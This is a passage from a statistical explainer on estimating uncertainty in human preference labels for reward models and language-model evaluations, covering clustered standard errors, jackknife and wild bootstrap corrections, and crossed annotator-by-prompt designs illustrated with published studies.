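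Simulating these updates is unnecessary for a single standard error, because their variance can be calculated directly as V_annotator + V_prompt + V_both. Simulation is useful for questions that involve many rewards together, such as how often a different response would rank first. The simulated updates omit whatever the straight-line approximation misses. They also use the residuals of the original fit, so a network that has memorised its labels needs held-out residuals here too. H is small enough to invert for the last layer but too big for all the weights of a large network, and each approximation to it adds its own error.

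### Ensembles trained on the same labels

Developers sometimes train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference data, changing only the order of the training examples. To find doubtful labels, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the ten reward differences for each pair of responses. The mean worked well for this purpose. It contradicted the recorded choice for about a quarter of the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label for 95.6% of the 500 validation pairs with the highest means and for 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest.

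The variance of a learned reward has two parts: how much the average result of training would change with new annotators and prompts, and how much a single run varies around that average. All ten models in such an ensemble learned from the same people, so the standard deviation across them reflects only the second part and is not a standard error for the reward. If the people who labelled the data like long answers more than other people do, all ten models will reward length too much, and the spread between them will not reflect this shared error.

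When the data determine all the weights of a linear reward on fixed features, the likelihood has a single maximum. Ten training runs on the same data in different orders therefore reach the same weights if each continues to convergence. The standard deviation across this ensemble is zero, but the true standard error in the constructed study with 40 annotators is 0.053.

The spread also does not track how contested a pair is. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the prompt asks for a singer's home address, and one reply refuses while the other complies. The mean difference was 9.16 and the standard deviation 0.99. For two nearly equivalent replies about a running routine, the figures were 0.0027 and 0.22. Across the training set, the spread was greatest at both ends of the scale, where the mean differences most strongly supported or contradicted the recorded label.

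Adding members to the ensemble makes its average reward less sensitive to random variation in training, but does not reduce the error from the choice of annotators. For the spread between members to reflect that error, each member must be trained on its own resample of annotators and prompts. If the members also differ in training order, the spread includes variance from both resampling and training. The spread of a second ensemble, whose members all train on the original data, gives a rough estimate of the variance from training alone.

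## Simulations of coverage with few or uneven clusters

The true reward behind real preference labels is unknown, so nobody can check directly whether an interval contains it. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true reward, generates many artificial data sets from it, computes a 95% interval from each, and finds the share of intervals that contain the chosen value. With 1,000 data sets and a true coverage of 95%, this share is typically off by about 0.7 percentage points because of sampling error.

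A simulation cannot show whether real annotators behave like the simulated ones. If the simulated annotators have fixed, normally distributed tastes but real annotators' tastes drift as they tire, real coverage may differ. Placebo studies come closer to real data because they randomly assign an invented treatment within a real data set, which keeps the real correlation between rows while making the true effect known to be zero. However, they only test intervals for effects of zero.

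Many studies report rejection rates instead of coverage. A 5% test rejects the true value exactly when the 95% interval excludes it, so a 10% rejection rate means 90% coverage.

### From interval width to coverage

If an estimate is unbiased and approximately normal, its coverage depends only on how the reported standard error compares with the true one:

coverage = 2Φ(1.96 × reported standard error / true standard error) − 1,

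where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a row-independent interval the ratio is 1/√D, with D the design effect. A design effect of 2 reduces coverage to 83%, and a design effect of 10 reduces it to 46%.

In the constructed study of the weight on length, the rule gives these results:

| Design | Row-independent standard error | True standard error | Coverage of the row-independent interval |
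|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 rows, 40 annotators | 0.0200 | 0.0527 | 54% |
| 100,000 rows, same people and prompts | 0.0063 | 0.0491 | 20% |
| 10,000 rows, 400 annotators | 0.0200 | 0.0274 | 85% |

Coverage falls as the data grow because extra rows narrow the reported interval but don't reduce the error from having only 40 annotators. With a million rows from the same people and prompts, coverage would be about 6%.

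Clustering by the wrong variable is nearly as bad as not clustering. In the first design, an interval clustered by prompt alone would cover 61% of the time, against 94% for one clustered by annotator alone. These figures assume that the clustered standard error is known exactly, but in practice it has to be estimated, and the estimate is less reliable when there are few annotators.

### Few annotators

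A variance estimated from only a few annotators is sometimes much too small, and the confidence interval is then likely to miss the true value. Coverage with the normal multiplier of 1.96 can be calculated exactly if all annotators do equal amounts of work, their tastes are normally distributed, and the clustered variance includes the usual factor of A/(A − 1) for A annotators.

| Annotators | Coverage with 1.96 | Multiplier that restores 95% |
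|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.8% | 2.78 |
| 7 | 90.2% | 2.45 |
| 10 | 91.8% | 2.26 |
| 20 | 93.5% | 2.09 |
| 40 | 94.3% | 2.02 |

The last column comes from the t distribution with A − 1 degrees of freedom. This correction is the easiest and should always come first, because it requires only the number of annotators.

The losses in the table are of the same order as those in published simulations. *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors* (Cameron, Gelbach and Miller, 2007) studied tests with 5 to 30 clusters, using simulations and a well-known placebo example about state laws. Standard methods could reject a true hypothesis 10% of the time, and a bootstrap that resamples the t statistic reduced this to the intended 5%.

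So having few annotators lowers coverage only moderately by itself, provided they contribute equally. In *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) find that the usual variance with a t multiplier is fairly reliable with 20 clusters in favourable cases, but unreliable with 200 or more in unfavourable ones. They therefore reject the common belief that 42 or 50 clusters are enough. Reliability depends mostly on how much the clusters differ from each other, in size or in other ways.

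### Refitting without each annotator

The usual clustered variance works badly with uneven clusters because it uses score contributions at the fitted weights, which every annotator's labels helped determine. Suppose Ann supplies a share w of the information about the weight on length. Her labels pull the estimate towards her own taste, so her residuals show only 1 − w times her actual deviation from the other annotators. The reduction is 2.5% if she is one of 40 equal annotators, but 50% if she supplies half of the information.

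The jackknife avoids this by refitting the model without each annotator in turn:

V_jackknife = ((A − 1)/A) × Σₐ (θ̂₍₋ₐ₎ − θ̂)(θ̂₍₋ₐ₎ − θ̂)ᵀ,

where θ̂₍₋ₐ₎ is the estimate without annotator a. If all annotators contribute equally, and the model is close to linear, this is the same as the usual clustered variance with its A/(A − 1) factor. The two differ when some annotators do much more than others, and then the jackknife is larger. A linear reward on frozen features needs only one quick refit per annotator. The refits are worth looking at in their own right, because they show whether the result depends on one person.

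MacKinnon and colleagues recommend using the jackknife variance routinely, with the same t multiplier. In the simulations they review, it tends to be more reliable than the alternatives, sometimes much more so. But it can also overcorrect and reject too rarely.

### Flipping signs

The wild cluster bootstrap replaces the t distribution with one built from the data. To test whether the weight on length is zero:

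1. Fit the model with that weight fixed at zero, and add up each annotator's score contributions.
2. Multiply each annotator's total by 1 or −1, with equal chance, and calculate the t statistic from the altered totals.
3. Repeat the second step many times. The p-value is the share of these t statistics that are at least as large, in absolute value, as the real one.

The 95% interval consists of all the values that such a test does not reject at the 5% level.

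The methods can disagree about whether a result is significant at the 5% level. In an invented example, six annotators did equal amounts of work, and their score totals with the weight fixed at zero are 8, 6, 5, 4, 2 and −1. The clustered t statistic is 3.1, which gives a p-value of 0.002 under the normal distribution and 0.027 under the t distribution with five degrees of freedom. Of the 64 ways to choose six signs, four produce a t statistic at least as large in absolute value as the real one, so the wild bootstrap gives a p-value of 4/64, or 0.063.

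The five annotators in the example allow only 32 sign patterns. Reversing every sign leaves the size of the t statistic unchanged, so the p-value cannot be below 2/32 = 0.063. When there are very few clusters, MacKinnon and colleagues suggest drawing the multipliers from Webb's six-point distribution.

Steps 1 and 2 work on score totals, so they do not need artificial labels. In a Bradley-Terry model, flipping the sign of a residual would produce a label that is neither 0 nor 1. Kline and Santos proposed this score version of the bootstrap for nonlinear models such as the logit, but there is less evidence for it than for the bootstrap in linear regression. MacKinnon and colleagues write that very little is known about how clustered tests behave in nonlinear models with limited data, and they suspect that these tests do worse than in linear models. A logistic regression is nearly linear when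 choice probabilities are close to 50%, so the linear results probably carry over in that case, but it would be unwise to rely on them when most comparisons are lopsided.

Nearly all of the simulations also use at most a few features. Rejection rates tend to rise with the number of features, and tests of several weights at once are less reliable than tests of one. A reward with thousands of features is far outside the range anyone has checked.

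### The corrections on real data

MacKinnon and colleagues tried all three corrections in a placebo study. They used American survey data on teenagers from 2005 to 2019, with 492,827 people in the regression for hours worked and 1,531,360 in those for employment and school enrolment. For each design, they repeated the following 10,000 times: they assigned an invented law to between 15 and 35 of the 51 states (counting Washington, DC) from a random year onwards, then tested whether it had an effect. The rejection rate should be 5%, and the table gives the lowest and highest rates over the three outcomes and the different numbers of states.

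| Clusters | Usual clustered variance | Jackknife variance | Wild bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 765 state-years | 24.8–32.2% | 19.3–25.9% | 20.6–27.1% |
| 51 states | 7.0–10.0% | 4.9–6.6% | 4.6–5.8% |
| 9 regions | 7.3–9.1% | 4.5–5.5% | 4.9–6.8% |

Without clustering, the tests rejected between 42.4% and 62.3% of the time. With clustering by state, the tests still rejected too often when the t multiplier was the only correction, and either of the other corrections removed most of the excess. Clustering by region worked about as well with only nine clusters, but having so few clusters makes the intervals wide.

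The first row shows the danger of clustering at too fine a level. A state-year is to a state roughly what a working day is to an annotator. Clustering by annotator and day would capture the effect of a bad mood that lasts a day but miss a taste for long answers that lasts for months. No small-sample correction makes up for that, and having 765 clusters instead of 51 makes the inference look more reliable than it is.

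### One annotator with a large share

The hardest case for all these methods is a data set with one cluster far larger than the rest. MacKinnon and colleagues describe simulations in which a single cluster contained half of the sample. With the usual clustered variance, the rejection rate rose with the number of clusters and approached 50% at 201.

A simplified calculation shows where the 50% comes from. Suppose Ann supplies half of the labels, 200 other annotators share the rest, and noise in individual choices is negligible. Let Ann's taste for length be u above the population average. The tastes of the other 200 nearly average out, so the estimate is wrong by about u/2. Ann's score total is half of what it should be, for the reason given above, so the clustered standard error is about |u|/4. The estimate is therefore almost exactly two standard errors from the truth, whatever the value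 of u, and the t multiplier of 1.97 puts the end of the interval at nearly the same distance. The interval misses the truth mainly when the small average deviation of the other 200 has the same sign as Ann's, which happens half the time.

In this simplified case the jackknife standard error is |u|/2, so the error is about one standard error and the interval nearly always contains the truth. The jackknife does less well in a more realistic simulation that MacKinnon and colleagues cite, where cluster sizes were proportional to company incorporations in each American state and the largest cluster held almost 53% of the observations. Tests using the jackknife rejected too often, though much less severely than tests using the usual variance. They add that the wild bootstrap also gets worse as clusters become more unequal. Even when the jackknife interval contains the truth, its width depends mostly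 on one person's taste, so it will be short if Ann merely happens to be close to the other annotators' average.

It is better to change the weighting. Suppose that in the constructed study one annotator labels every prompt once, giving 2,000 of the 10,000 labels, and the other 39 share the remaining 8,000. The true standard error rises from 0.053 to 0.075. Discarding 1,795 of the busy annotator's labels, so that everyone has about 205, brings it back to 0.054. Throwing away 18% of the data makes the estimate more precise, because it reduces the influence of one person's taste. (Giving the same rows less weight in the fit would achieve as much without deleting anything.)

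The effective number of clusters, a measure by Carter, Schnepel and Steigerwald, is a useful warning sign, and MacKinnon and colleagues recommend reporting it. In its simplest form, it is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the clusters' shares of the information about the weight in question. The 40 annotators with one busy colleague count as about 18 clusters, and the 201 annotators including Ann count as about 4. The 51 states in the employment survey data count as 13.

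Very small clusters don't harm coverage. If 25 annotators gave about 200 labels each and another 15 left after a few labels, the intervals behave as they would with 25 annotators, so it would be a mistake to report the sample as 40 annotators.

The shares must be calculated for the particular weight, because an annotator with an ordinary workload can still dominate a single weight. Suppose one person labelled all the medical prompts, and the reward has a feature that occurs only in medical answers. That person's score total for the feature is zero at the fitted weights, and everyone else's is zero because they never saw the feature. The clustered variance for that weight is then zero or close to it. The same problem arises in economics when only one cluster receives a treatment, and MacKinnon and colleagues say that the standard error can then easily be too small by a factor of five or more.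 The wild bootstrap has the opposite problem and almost never rejects the null hypothesis. The only remedy is to have other people label medical prompts too.

### Annotators and prompts together

Evidence about coverage is more limited when data are clustered in two ways at once. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2006) tested the two-way formula on simulated data with two sets of random effects, much like annotator and prompt effects, and on a placebo law that varied in two dimensions. Their paper, *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering*, is an early version of the work that introduced the formula. Researchers usually set the degrees of freedom to one less than the smaller number of clusters, so a study with seven annotators and 1,000 prompts would use six.

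A t distribution with degrees of freedom based on the number of clusters is not always cautious enough. MacKinnon and colleagues estimated the effect of the minimum wage on teenagers' hours, clustering by state and by year. With 15 years of data, the t distribution with 14 degrees of freedom gave a p-value of 0.02, and a wild bootstrap gave 0.13. We can't know which is more accurate, so a conclusion that depends on the choice of method is not secure.

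The data closest in structure to preference labels come from Facebook, with users in place of annotators and items in place of prompts. In *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, Bakshy and Eckles (2013) used records of users' clicks on adverts, search results and news stories. For each kind of data, they randomly split users who had received the same treatment into two groups and tested for a difference in click rates, repeating this 500 times.

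In data from real people, intervals from resampling individual rows had poor coverage, which fell further as the days went by and the same users and items recurred. After two weeks of search data, these intervals falsely indicated a difference nearly half the time. Resampling users gave about the right coverage, while resampling both users and items (the pigeonhole bootstrap with random weights) gave slightly too much.

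It would be easy to conclude that clustering by annotator is enough. But the items mattered little in this test because the same items appeared in both groups with the same effect, so item effects largely cancelled in the difference. Bakshy and Eckles therefore simulated a treatment that had no effect on average but helped some adverts and hurt others. With a moderate amount of such variation, an advert's effects in the two groups still had a correlation of 0.75, yet coverage from resampling users alone fell to 87.5%. Resampling both remained slightly conservative. (They withdrew a further set of results, on groups that see different items, after finding a software error.)

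In preference data, differences between prompts would cancel in an experiment that gives two groups of annotators different instructions and the same prompts. They contribute fully to the error when a weight on length is estimated from a single data set. Clustering by both annotator and prompt is therefore the better default, although it makes the intervals somewhat too wide. In the constructed study, the pigeonhole interval would cover the true value 97% of the time with 40 annotators and 99.5% with 400.

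### Grouped questions and AI judges

Evaluations of language models raise the same problem when questions come in groups. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. The clustered errors were 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, which asks several questions about each reading passage, 1.88 times on MGSM, which repeats each mathematics problem in several languages, and 3.05 times on DROP, another reading test. If the clustered errors are right, ordinary 95% intervals would contain the true score about 92%, 70% and 48% of the time, respectively.

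Miller recommends intervals based on the central limit theorem, with clustering where needed. These are reasonable for tests with hundreds of independent groups but can fail badly with few. If a policy beats a weak baseline on 95% of prompts, it has a 36% chance of winning every prompt in a test of 20. The estimated standard error is then zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which excludes the true rate of 95%. Coverage is therefore about 64%. Using a t multiplier does not help, because the standard error it multiplies is zero, and neither does having five annotators per prompt if they all agree. Wilson's interval for a proportion does not use the estimated standard error, and after 20 wins in 20 it would run from 84% to 100%.

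*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines variation between judges that are language models. It uses 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Three AI judges scored every match with each of five wordings of the judging instructions. The ordinary interval, which used one judge and one wording, had reasonable coverage with 100 matches but only 78% with 2,000. An interval that also modelled variation between judges and wordings had coverage at or above 95% throughout.

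Coverage can drop to 78% even when combinations of judge and wording differ only slightly. By the rule above, 78% coverage means that the true error was about 1.6 times the reported one. If each match counts as a win or a loss, a spread of roughly 1.4 percentage points between the combinations is enough to produce that ratio. With 100 matches, the same spread would leave coverage at 94%, because ordinary sampling error would be much larger than the spread.

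The true value in this study was the average score over the same three judges and five wordings. Messing points out that the wider interval is too wide for estimating this average, because it allows for new judges and new wordings. Resampling only the matches would be enough for the fixed panel. Coverage of at least 95% was therefore easier to reach, and it does not show that the interval has the right width for judges outside the panel.

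AI judges are also only a stand-in for human annotators. One judge scoring every match corresponds to a study with a single annotator, and almost all human data sets have more than one. Messing chose the three models deliberately, so they are not a sample from a population the way a vendor's annotators might be. People also tire, learn and change their minds, and each usually sees only a small part of the data. The study is good evidence that adding rows does not remove error shared by every row, but estimating the size of that error among human annotators requires data on people.

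## An experiment in which every annotator judged every pair

In a crossed design, every annotator judges every pair. Few preference studies use this design, because it uses many labels on few pairs. But it is the clearest way to measure how much annotators and pairs vary. The constructed examples had to use assumed values for this variation.

### Separating people from pairs

Suppose A annotators judge the same P pairs of stories by two models. A label is 1 if the annotator chose the first model's story and 0 otherwise. Split each label's deviation from the overall rate into an annotator effect, a pair effect and noise, with variances σ_a², σ_p² and σ_e², as in Owen's analysis of the bootstrap. All annotators judged the same pairs, so the pair effects add the same amount to everyone's average and can't make one average differ from another. This gives

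variance between annotators' averages = σ_a² + σ_e²/P,

variance between pairs' averages = σ_p² + σ_e²/A.

The variation left after removing both sets of averages gives σ_e², and the two equations then give σ_a² and σ_p².

Ordinary preference data often lack this structure. If each pair has only one label, the pair effect and the noise always occur together, and no calculation can separate them. Annotators' averages may also differ because they judged different pairs. If Ann's batch contained more of the pairs in which the first model did well, she will seem to favour that model. Random assignment makes these differences average out, but assignment isn't random if, for example, a vendor sends coding questions to programmers.

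A crossed design has a limit too. Ann's particular reaction to one pair counts as noise unless she judges that pair more than once.

### Seven annotators and sixty pairs of stories

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used a crossed design to test whether models trained to reason at length before answering also write better fiction. Two of its three matchups compared GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o, once with GPT-5 setting its own amount of reasoning and once with its reasoning effort set to high. The third compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but lacks R1's training in reasoning.

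The researchers took 20 premises from two websites for writers and had the models in each of three matchups write a story of about 500 words on every premise, which made 60 pairs. Seven undergraduates each judged all 60 pairs without knowing which model had written which story. They made six choices per pair, with no ties allowed: one each on authenticity, empathy, engagement, the power to provoke emotion, narrative complexity, and overall preference. Each of the 18 combinations of matchup and question therefore has 140 labels.

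For each combination, the researchers fitted a logistic model with crossed intercepts:

logit P(annotator a prefers the reasoning model's story in pair i) = β₀ + uᵢ + vₐ.

Here uᵢ and vₐ are normally distributed effects of the pair and the annotator. The fit estimates the variance of each, and the interval for β₀ accounts for both. The table compares these intervals, converted to percentages, with row-independent intervals from the same 140 labels.

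| Matchup (overall preference) | Share preferring the first model | Row-independent interval | Crossed-model interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic) vs. GPT-4o | 60.0% | 51.9–68.1% | 43.4–77.5% |
| GPT-5 (high) vs. GPT-4o | 62.9% | 54.9–70.9% | 45.7–80.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 vs. DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 34.7–51.1% | 27.4–57.5% |

The row-independent intervals extend about 8 percentage points on either side of the observed share. The crossed intervals are 2.1, 2.2 and 1.8 times as wide. Treating the labels as independent would make both GPT-5 results statistically significant (p = 0.018 and 0.002), but both crossed intervals include 50%. The 60.0% result corresponds to a Bradley-Terry reward difference of 0.41, with a row-independent interval from 0.08 to 0.76 and a crossed interval from −0.27 to 1.24.

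### Where the extra width comes from

The researchers also published each annotator's results for the GPT-5 matchups, so readers can check the model with simple arithmetic. The table gives the share of 20 pairs in which each annotator preferred GPT-5's story overall.

| Annotator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic) | 30% | 55% | 55% | 50% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
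| GPT-5 (high) | 45% | 60% | 60% | 30% | 80% | 75% | 90% |

In the first row, the shares have a standard deviation of 19.8 points. If all seven annotators had the same 60% probability of choosing GPT-5, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 16.5 points for real differences in taste. Dividing 19.8 by √7 gives a standard error of 7.5 points for the average, compared with 4.1 if the labels were independent. With the t multiplier for seven annotators, the interval runs from 41.7% to 78.3%, close to the one from the crossed model.

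The second row comes from the same people judging a different 40 stories. The correlation between the rows is 0.79, which would be surprising if the differences between annotators were mostly chance. In both rows, annotator 7 strongly prefers GPT-5's fiction and annotator 1 prefers GPT-4o's.

As in the constructed study of length, more labels from the same people help little. Pooling the two matchups doubles the number of labels to 280 and reduces the row-independent standard error from 4.1 points to 2.9, but the standard error computed from the seven people's pooled shares is still 7.3. With about 23 annotators, each judging only 20 pairs, the standard error would fall to the 4.1 points that the row-independent formula gives for seven annotators.

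Annotators' persistent tastes add less uncertainty when estimating whether extra reasoning helped GPT-5. Its share was 2.9 points higher with high effort than with automatic effort. Each annotator judged both matchups, so much of their general liking for GPT-5 cancels in the difference. The standard error across the seven annotators' individual differences is 5.0 points, slightly less than the 5.8 points calculated by treating rows as independent. The 2.9-point difference is smaller than either standard error, so the data can't show whether extra reasoning makes a difference, even if clustering by annotator is ignored.

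### Resampling pairs or annotators

The researchers checked the crossed model by resampling whole pairs and, separately, whole annotators, 10,000 times each. The intervals excluded 50% in 10 of the 18 combinations when they resampled pairs, and in 5 when they resampled annotators. The crossed model's intervals also excluded 50% in 5. Intervals calculated from the published shares as if rows were independent exclude 50% in 11.

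Clustering by pair alone was therefore hardly better than no clustering. It removed only one result, DeepSeek-R1's lead in narrative complexity, where R1 won 58.6% of the labels. In each matchup, GPT-5 led in overall preference in at least 99.9% of the resamples of pairs. That is strong evidence about how these seven annotators would judge more stories of the same kind, but not about whether seven other students would also prefer GPT-5.

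Removing one of seven annotators moves the average by only a sixth of that person's distance from it, so a calculation that leaves out one annotator at a time can look more reassuring than it should. The researchers concluded that no individual drives the results because leaving out any one person changed the overall share across all three matchups by at most 4.1 points. In the automatic GPT-5 matchup, the share rises to 65% without annotator 1 and falls to 55% without annotator 7. A standard error of 7.5 points implies shifts of this size.

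The five significant results from the crossed model also need some caution. The researchers did not adjust for testing 18 intervals, so about one would exclude 50% by chance if no model had an advantage. Their intervals also come from likelihood profiles, which are somewhat too narrow with seven annotators (in the simplest balanced case, a 95% interval of this kind covers the true value about 92% of the time). GPT-5's lead on engagement with high effort has an interval from 50.1% to 80.7%, but a t interval from the seven annotators' shares starts at 47.9%, so the significance of this result depends on the method. The intervals for empathy and emotion in the GPT-5 matchups are further from 50%.

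### How large the correlations are

The model's variances are on the log-odds scale. To turn one into an intraclass correlation, divide it by the sum of both variances and π²/3, which is about 3.29 and is the variance of the logistic noise in a single choice. *LLM-as-a-judge for infection prevention and control and antimicrobial resistance impact*, in which language models rated health messages, uses the same conversion to turn a variance of 0.616 between messages into a correlation of 0.151. For the story data it gives these figures:

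| Question and matchup | Pair variance | Annotator variance | Pair correlation | Annotator correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, GPT-5 (automatic) | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Overall, GPT-5 (high) | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Overall, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Authenticity, GPT-5 (high) | 0.30 | 1.02 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Empathy, GPT-5 (high) | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

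These correlations are on the model's underlying scale. Correlations between the recorded choices are a little smaller, about 0.12 for annotators in the first row. For pairs, the researchers report a correlation between recorded choices of 0.030 for overall preference across all three matchups.

A pair has 7 labels, so a pair correlation of 0.030 gives a design effect of 1 + 6 × 0.030 = 1.18. An annotator has 20 labels in a matchup, so an annotator correlation of 0.12 gives 1 + 19 × 0.12 = 3.3. Because an annotator has more labels than a pair, annotators would increase the variance more even if the two correlations were equal. The two correlations are nearly swapped between the last two rows of the table, but the crossed interval is 47 points wide for authenticity, where annotators vary more, and 27 points wide for empathy, where pairs vary more.

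Annotator variance is larger than pair variance in 12 of the 18 combinations, with medians of 0.38 and 0.28. The researchers take this to mean that who reads a pair matters more than which pair it is. The count is less decisive than it seems, because the fit put the pair variance at exactly zero in six of those 12, and without those six the combinations split evenly, six each way. The pattern also differs by model, with annotator variance larger in 10 of the 12 GPT-5 combinations but only two of the six DeepSeek combinations.

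The small pair variance also may not generalize to ordinary preference data. Both stories in each pair came from a strong model following the same instructions, so neither was likely to be clearly worse the way a wrong answer about the South African president is. The researchers cite three pairs on which all seven annotators agreed overall as evidence that people converge when the difference in quality is clear. But at these preference rates, we would expect one or two unanimous pairs out of 60 even if the annotators' choices were independent.

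### How far to trust the variances

Seven people are too few to measure precisely how much annotators differ. If annotators' true shares are roughly normal, a 95% interval for the standard deviation of 19.8 points in the automatic GPT-5 matchup runs from 12.7 to 43.6. After subtracting chance variation, the correlation between one annotator's labels could be from about 0.02 to 0.7. The estimate of 0.12 is within the range that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose for their illustrations, but it can't confirm their figures, which were for groups of annotators and not for one person's labels.

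The researchers chose the seven annotators from 70 applicants in the English and psychology departments of one university, based on their English, their interest in the research and their experience reviewing stories. Shared training might make them more alike than ordinary readers, or strong literary opinions might make them less alike. Either way, the crossed interval applies to similar students, not to everyone who uses GPT-5.

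The six singular fits, which estimate the pair variance as zero, are less damaging than they look. With 20 pairs and seven labels on each, an estimate of zero is common even when pairs differ. A true pair variance of 0.2 would produce one roughly a quarter of the time. Overlooking that much variance would make the standard error in the automatic GPT-5 matchup only about 4% too small, because each pair has so few labels. An error of the same size in the annotator variance would matter much more.

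The published shares and intervals also refer to different quantities. The 60.0% is an average over annotators and pairs, while the interval is for β₀, the log-odds for a typical annotator and pair, meaning ones whose effects are zero. Because the logistic curve flattens towards its ends, averaging over people with different tastes pulls the share towards 50%. An average of 60.0% with an annotator variance of 0.49 corresponds to about 60.8% for the typical annotator, and the 62.9% corresponds to about 64.0%. These gaps are small next to intervals 34 points wide. They also vanish at 50%, so the mismatch doesn't affect which results are significant. It would matter if annotators differed very widely and the share were far from 50%.

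The design has three limitations. Every annotator saw the two stories of a pair in the same order, so a general habit of choosing the story on the left would look like a pair effect. Each premise appears in all three matchups, so the 60 pairs are not independent when pooled. Each model also contributed only one story per premise, so the pair effect combines how well the premise suits the model with how good that one story happened to be.

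The researchers had an ensemble of language models judge the same pairs. The ensemble preferred the reasoning model in 59 of 60 pairs, while 55.2% of the human labels favored that model. If the pairs are treated as independent, the Wilson interval for the ensemble runs from 91% to nearly 100%. This is far narrower than the intervals for the human annotators, but it measures only how consistently one judge would behave on new pairs.

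### Other studies that model both

Other recent pairwise studies fit similar models but seldom publish both variances. Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, compared six commercial speech systems, each with eight voices. Each annotator judged only some of the comparisons, up to 30, and nine to eleven people answered each question about a comparison. Their Bradley-Terry model includes an effect for each annotator's opinion of each system, the closest counterpart to the annotator effect in the story study, but they don't report that effect's variance.

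Girard and colleagues do report how much the voices within a system vary. For the question of which speaker people would rather talk to, the standard deviation between voices was 0.73 times that between systems (interval 0.49 to 0.93). For the question of which sounded more human, the ratio was 0.82. By these ratios, if a study used one voice per system, the choice of voice would account for 35% to 40% of the apparent variance between systems, even with unlimited annotators. They also state whether each probability is for a typical annotator or an average over annotators, which avoids the mismatch in the story study.

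Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, fitted crossed intercepts for annotators and questions in a test of models trained to reflect national values. They had 104 people in India, Brazil and Japan each compare a trained model with the original on 10 of 36 prompts. The probability that an annotator chose the trained model as typical of national values was 0.66 (z = 4.26). The main text doesn't give the variances, but these two figures imply a standard error of about 0.16 on the log-odds scale. Treating the 1,040 labels as independent would give 0.065. The standard error from the fitted model is about 2.4 times as large, a slightly bigger increase than in the story study, though part of it comes from a third random effect, for differences between countries.

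Rating studies report variances more often, but those aren't directly comparable. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated the emojis that language models chose for sentences, in a fully crossed design. Annotators accounted for 29.1% of the variance from random factors and item difficulty for 7.3%. An annotator who gives everything a high score adds to that 29.1%, but her generosity would cancel out if she were choosing between two responses. Differences between annotators matter for a comparison when they favour different models, and there is some evidence that these annotators did. Gemma-3-27B stayed first in the ranking when one annotator was removed, but Claude-3-Haiku came first without another and Mistral-Large without the third.

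Evidence from ratings also supports recruiting more people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compared simulations that track each annotator's behaviour across items with simulations that draw new annotators for every item. For one error measure on DICES, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, tracking annotators raised the best number of annotators per item from 40 to 100.

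*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) already reports a crossed pairwise study of that size, in which 100 annotators compared answers from language models with answers from real people, and every annotator judged every item. It reports win rates by majority vote and average agreement between annotators, which don't separate the two variances, but the individual labels could be used to do so. With 100 annotators, the standard deviation of their shares would be known to within about 15%, whereas with the seven in the story study the true value could be more than double the estimate.

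## What released preference data show about clustering

Clustering by prompt made almost no difference to the width of intervals in labels from Chatbot Arena, although the simulations suggest it should widen them. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) took the 34 pairs of policies with at least 200 labels each, leaving out ties. For each pair, Lee calculated the standard error of the win rate twice, first treating the labels as independent and then allowing any correlation between labels on the same prompt. The median ratio of the two standard errors was 1.000, and the 99th percentile was below 1.001.

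The ratio is close to 1 because almost no prompt recurs. Arena's annotators write their own prompts, and within a pair of policies over 99.9% of prompts had a single label. Lee found only one prompt with two labels. Clustering has no effect when each cluster is a single row, so the ratio would have been close to 1 even if two people judging the same prompt always agreed.

Each Arena label comes with a new prompt, so the ordinary standard error of a win rate already includes the variation between prompts. The test can't support Lee's broader conclusion that correlation between judgments is negligible in these data, because both standard errors treat two labels by the same person on different prompts as independent.

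### A benchmark that reuses its prompts

MT-Bench is a fixed set of 80 questions. According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release*, the human judgments of MT-Bench answers cover six policies and come mostly from graduate students. Several people judge the same pair of answers, so clustering by prompt could matter. Lee reports the ratio of standard errors only for Arena, but compares how win rates vary in the two data sets, using medians over the pairs of policies that appear in both.

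| Variance of the win rate | Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Between prompts | 0.102 | 0.066 |
| Within prompts | 0.000 | 0.015 |

Lee concludes that MT-Bench's curated prompts reduce the variation between prompts by a factor of about 1.5. The zero in the table casts doubt on this, since people surely disagree about some Arena prompts. When a prompt has only one label, its win rate is either 0 or 1, so all the noise in people's choices counts as variation between prompts.

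If one policy had an 88.5% chance of winning on every prompt, the variance between prompts with one label each would be 0.885 × 0.115 = 0.102. This equals Arena's figure, although the prompts do not differ. Two independent labels per prompt would halve the variance to 0.051. MT-Bench's lower variance could therefore come from averaging several labels, and we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference comes from the choice of prompts.

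Reusing prompts also limits the benefit of collecting more labels. MT-Bench has 80 prompts. If two labels on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.3, then labels comparing a pair of policies could never provide more information than about 267 independent labels (80/0.3), however many were collected. This limit matters for claims about how the policies would do on other prompts, but not for a score on these 80.

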